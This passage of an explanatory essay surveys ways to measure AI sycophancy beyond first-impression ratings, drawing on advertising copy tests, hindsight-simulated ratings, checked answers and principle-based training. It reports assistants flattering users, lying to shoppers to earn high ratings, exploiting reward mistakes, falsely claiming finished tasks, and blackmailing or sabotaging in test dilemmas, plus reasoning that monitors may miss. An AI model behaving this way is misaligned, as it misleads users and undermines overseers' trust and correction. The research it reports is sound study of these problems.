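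The operators have also begun to rank models by what happens when people use them for longer tasks. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a new ranking in June 2026 that uses signals such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to ask again. These signals can mislead too. One measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score well, while one that was right the first time got no credit. The operators changed that signal in September.

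In October they added an Alignment Index, based on failures in real use such as unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims to have finished a task. Someone who is satisfied with an answer could easily miss these failures. However, the announcement doesn't list agreement with a mistaken user among its examples, and the site's other rankings don't measure it separately. We therefore can't tell from a model's place in these rankings whether it is less sycophantic than the models of April 2025.

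Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' questionable conduct about half the time. This is a useful starting point, but it is a single measurement of one kind of sycophancy. A model might learn to correct factual mistakes and still tell people that they were right to quarrel with their sister. Measuring a trend would require putting the same questions to successive models.

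After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let bad behaviour block a release even if users liked the model. How much such tests catch will depend on whether they resemble real use. OpenAI has seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, and a test consisting of one question in a new conversation would miss these. An average score could also hide serious harm to a few vulnerable people, as it did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

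## Measures that do not depend on first impressions

A test for sycophancy checks how a model behaves, whether or not users like that behavior. Advertising researchers, regulators and AI developers have tried several other ways to judge a text without relying on people's first reactions. Each method introduces a new proxy, and most cost much more than asking people which text they prefer.

### Measuring what people intend to do

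Campaign researchers can show each version of a message to a different group and compare what the groups then intend to do, instead of asking people to judge the message. People often fail to do what they say they will, but this matters less if they fail about equally often in every group.

The main evidence for this method is *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, in which O'Keefe examined 317 studies of 22 message variations, such as whether to present one side of an argument or both. When one version did better than another, its advantage was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. According to figures that Tappin and Hewitt (2024) cite in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, the results for intentions and behaviour were in the same direction in 102 of 109 comparisons (94%), and those for attitudes and behaviour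 in 49 of 60 (82%). By contrast, the higher-rated message changed more minds in only 58% of the pairs in O'Keefe's 2018 review.

Some of the 94% agreement probably comes from chance errors that affect both measures. If keener people happen to be in one group, that group will report stronger intentions and also do more afterwards, even if the messages are equally good. In the earlier example, where two messages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation and 50 people read each, an experiment would favour the better message 84% of the time. If the chance errors in intentions and behaviour were independent, the two results would agree only 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). Agreement of 94% therefore requires bigger differences, bigger samples or errors that both measures share. Shared errors don't help a campaign, because it will show the winning message to different people.

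A campaign needs to know the correlation ρ between messages' true effects in a survey and their true effects in the field. Tappin and Hewitt found only a few studies that had tested the same messages in both settings. Their best guess for ρ was 0.50, with a pessimistic value of 0.20 and an optimistic value of 0.80.

They used these values to work out whether testing pays for itself. Their model campaign has a budget of $105,000, the average for 376 real campaigns about COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook and Instagram, which spent $5.68 per additional vaccination. A small test of two messages, at $1,000 per message and $0.75 for each of 900 respondents, costs $2,675. If μ is the average effect of a message, τ the standard deviation of the true effects and $s$ the random error in one message's result, choosing the better performer of two improves the average effect by about

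$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\times\frac{\tau}{\mu}\times\rho\times\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}$$

The table applies this formula to Tappin and Hewitt's three sets of values. It assumes that a third of the respondents see each message and the rest see neither. The last column allows for the money the campaign can no longer spend on advertising.

| Assumptions | μ | τ/μ | ρ | Gain from choosing the winner | Change in the campaign's total effect |
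|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.4% | −1.2% |
| Best guess | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 6.4% | +4.7% |
| Optimistic | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 24.4% | +22.4% |

The best guess is that the test leads to about 860 more vaccinations. Tappin and Hewitt's own simulations, which also cover larger tests, suggest that testing is probably worthwhile at $105,000 and is worthwhile under a wide range of assumptions from about $210,000. If the campaign instead chose messages by their ratings, and those ratings did not correlate with the messages' effects, it would pay for the test and gain nothing.

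A developer could test an assistant's answers in the same way, by giving two answers to different groups of users and comparing the results. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation would require about 390 people per answer. At $0.75 per person, each pair would cost about $590, far more than a single human comparison. The developer would not need a conclusive result for every pair, though, because a reward model can learn from many noisy results, as Meta's did from clicks.

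The choice of outcome matters more than what it costs to measure. A developer who measures how far users come to agree with an answer will train a persuasive model, whether or not it is truthful. If users instead take a short quiz afterwards on questions with known answers, a larger effect on their scores means that they learned more that is true. The quiz is still a proxy, and a model could learn to teach only what it covers.

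### What an advertisement leads people to believe

Regulators have to separate what an advertisement makes people believe from whether the belief is true. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses copy tests to measure what people believe. Andrews and Maronick (1995) quote its preference for "direct evidence of what consumers actually thought upon reading the advertisement".

Pechmann and Andrews describe the usual test as showing the challenged advertisement to about 100 people and a control to another 100. The best control is often the same advertisement with the challenged claim removed, but the control can also be another advertisement for the brand or no advertisement. In a case about Stouffer's frozen meals, participants were aged 25 to 54, did most of their household's food shopping, and had bought a frozen main course in the past three months. People on medically supervised diets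 could not take part.

The questions run from general to specific. In a hypothetical case about fat, interviewers first ask what the advertisement says or suggests about the brand's products. After people look at the advertisement again, interviewers ask whether it says or suggests anything about fat, and only then whether it suggests that the products are low-fat, high-fat or neither. They may also ask about something that neither advertisement mentions, such as sugar, to find out how many people say yes to everything.

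The result is the difference between the groups. Suppose 45 of the 100 people who saw the challenged advertisement think it says the food is low in fat, and 20 of the 100 who saw the control think the same. The claim then accounts for 25 percentage points, give or take about 13. Without the control group, the FTC would blame the advertisement for a belief that many people get from the brand's name or earlier campaigns.

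The FTC relies on evidence other than the copy test to establish how much fat the food contains. Under its policy on substantiation, an advertiser needs a "reasonable basis" for a claim. How much evidence this requires depends on the type of claim and product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefits of a true one, the cost of getting the evidence, and how much evidence experts consider reasonable. Viewers' enjoyment of the advertisement isn't a factor in the copy test or in judging substantiation, so popularity is no defence. The standard is still a proxy for truth, because a claim with a reasonable basis can later turn out to be wrong.

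This method could also detect paltering, the misleading use of true statements. In the earlier example, an investment fund was described only by its strong past returns. A developer could ask readers of that description how risky they think the fund is, ask the same question of readers whose version mentions the risks, and compare both groups' answers with each other and with the fund's record.

Copy testing an assistant's answers would be slow, however. The FTC tests advertisements that millions of people may see and that someone has already challenged, while an assistant writes a new answer for almost every user. Testing each answer on two hundred people is feasible for a few common questions about medicines or loans, but not for a whole training run. The tests can also go wrong. Pechmann and Andrews mention halo effects, in which people treat anything in the advertisement as part of the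 challenged claim. It is also sometimes hard to remove the claim without changing the rest of the advertisement.

### Asking after the consequences

The shop assistant learned to say yes because shoppers rated it before finding out what they had bought. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, tried collecting the rating later, using a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A simulated shopper talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, a language model simulates what happens next, and the shopper gives a rating only after that.

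The argument for waiting is easiest to see by comparing two values. Let $s$ be the facts about the product, $a$ what the shopper does after the conversation, and $U$ how well that turns out. An immediate rating and a delayed one are estimates of

$$V_{\text{now}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s,a)]\qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{later}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s,a)]$$

where $b$ is what the shopper believes after the conversation and $P$ is what the simulator predicts without having seen the conversation. The assistant can change $b$ by talking, but it can't change $P$.

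Suppose that buying a television is worth 1 if it has the right screen and −1 if it doesn't, and that buying nothing is worth 0. The television lacks the right screen. If the assistant says otherwise and the shopper is 90% convinced, the purchase seems worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 at first but turns out to be worth −1. If the assistant tells the truth, the shopper leaves, and the value is 0 both at first and later. The lie therefore gets a higher rating than the truth if ratings are collected immediately, but a lower one if they are collected later.

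Liang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters to play both the shoppers and the simulator. They scored a purchase as −1 if the product lacked what the shopper needed, and otherwise as the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. A Llama 2 model trained on immediate ratings had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its shoppers' average score was −0.71. With training on delayed ratings, the average rating was 0.41 and the average score was 0.18.

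The researchers then tested two versions of Llama 3 on 200 real people, 100 for each version. Each participant received a requirement, such as a particular screen resolution, then asked the assistant about three products and decided whether to buy one. Participants rated the assistant, and buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

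| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the two assistants differed by only 0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.28, so an ordinary copy test would have shown a tie. Yet people who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings did worse, on average, than if they had bought nothing. First ratings were significantly correlated with how well people had bought only among those who used the other assistant.

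This study is some of the best evidence that the timing of a rating matters, because real people judged the results and were randomly assigned an assistant. But they didn't spend their own money or live with a television, and the consequence was a message on the screen. The training used no human ratings or real consequences.

The simulated outcome is itself a proxy. Liang and colleagues point out that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulator's mistakes, since the simulator isn't given the conversation. When they used the small assistant's own, less accurate model as the simulator, the average purchase score was still positive, at 0.12. But the assistant could learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulator predicted that 95% of such televisions had the right screen, the later value of the lie in the example would be 0.9, and delayed ratings would also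 reward the lie.

A product either has a feature or lacks it, so these outcomes were fairly easy to simulate. Simulating how a marriage turns out after someone follows a chatbot's advice would be much harder. Some mistakes also stay hidden even after the outcome. In the user study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the assistant had wrongly told that no product was suitable would never have found out.

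### Checked answers and scoring rules

When a program can check an answer, a developer doesn't need anyone's opinion of it, whether immediate or delayed. In both the mathematics and programming experiments described earlier, models trained on an answer key or a full set of tests became more accurate than models trained on approval. For these tasks, rewarding answers that pass the check closes most of the gap between how good answers seem and how good they are, and it takes almost no extra work once someone has written the tests.

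A better check closes more of the gap. Wen's team used two tests for the shallow reward and an average of 34 to judge correctness. A program that gives the wrong result for 10% of possible inputs would pass two randomly chosen tests 81% of the time, but 34 tests only about 3% of the time. Even 34 tests may miss a fault that rarely appears, and they don't measure whether anyone else can understand the code.

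Researchers have begun to use such checks for honesty and flattery too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that improved a model's results on public tests of ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

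The public tests serve as the proxy here. A flattering answer can't score well on them by pleasing a rater, but they detect only failures that someone has already recognised and written a test for, as OpenAI learned in April 2025.

Developers can write scoring rules for questions that have no answer key. A rule for the question about two medicines might give two points for naming the dangerous interaction and one for advising the user to call a pharmacist. A warm tone gets no points under this rule, whereas a rater choosing between whole answers might reward it without noticing. This approach has some support from advertising, where Armstrong's checklist of principles identified the more memorable advertisement more often than experts' combined judgement did.

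A list of rules leaves out whatever its writers didn't think of. An answer could earn all three points and still recommend a harmful dose, unless another rule covers doses. The AI judge that applies the rules also needs facts to check the answer against. Baidu's judge had the advertiser's page, but a judge that sees only the answer has little basis for applying a rule such as "is accurate".

### Correcting reward models for style

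Developers can also keep the human ratings and correct the reward model's bias toward length, lists and other superficial traits. This requires no new outcome data and few new ratings, but developers can easily overcorrect.

Suppose a reward model's score equals merit plus 0.3 times length, and that longer answers tend to be better, with merit rising by 0.3 per unit of length (all in standard deviations). A developer who fits a line to the scores will find that they rise by 0.6 per unit of length. Subtracting all of this leaves merit minus 0.3 times length, so a long answer now scores lower than a short one of equal merit. The bias is as large as before but now favors short answers. This is one way to produce the overcorrected reward models described earlier.

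The developer needs to know how length alone affects the score. Rewriting the same answer at different lengths, as Bharadwaj's team did, comes close to measuring this, as long as the rewriting doesn't also make the answer clearer or vaguer.

Even a perfect correction leaves the raters' other mistakes in place. The ratings remain the proxy, with one known fault removed.

### Training on stated principles

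A developer can also write down how a model should behave and train it on the reasons for that behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic, mainly on the older models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI system can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 did something like this 22% of the time.

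Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant had behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. An AI judge had picked those examples. The results were even worse when the team picked them with the preference model it used for RLHF (its reward model). Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was bad at recognising good behaviour in such situations. Most of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary conversations, in which the model could not take actions.

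When the example answers discussed the ethics of the situation instead of merely avoiding the bad action, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. The team then got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which users, not the AI, faced a dilemma and asked for advice. Claude drafted each answer in these conversations, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

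The smaller set was 28 times more efficient, and the model trained on it also behaved better in a separate automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test had not substantially improved audit results. A developer who trains directly on a test can therefore get an excellent score and lose the ability to detect the problem.

This method could reduce the influence of first impressions, because the standard is a written document rather than a rater's reaction. But the experiments were about blackmail and sabotage, so they don't show that users would get less flattery or fewer false answers. The method also relies on a proxy, which is Claude's reading of the document. Claude wrote and rewrote the examples, so any misreading could pass into the training data. Kutasov and colleagues also say that the method does not replace good rewards, and they don't believe it would stop a model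 from learning to exploit mistakes in a reward if the reward encourages it to.

The hardest thing to predict is whether the improvement will carry over to situations unlike those in training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December post about Anthropic's research on the inner workings of its models, Lindsey (2026) warns that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than a new experimental result, but it comes from people who study the internals of the newest Claude models. It is compatible with the finding by Kutasov's team that some training data generalised well while very similar-looking data didn't.

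Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read the reasoning may miss more. Lindsey's team is working on tools that examine a model's internal activity directly. These tools might one day show when a model is telling a user something it has reason to think is false, even if the answer sounds convincing. However, Wen's team had little success with an early attempt in 2024.
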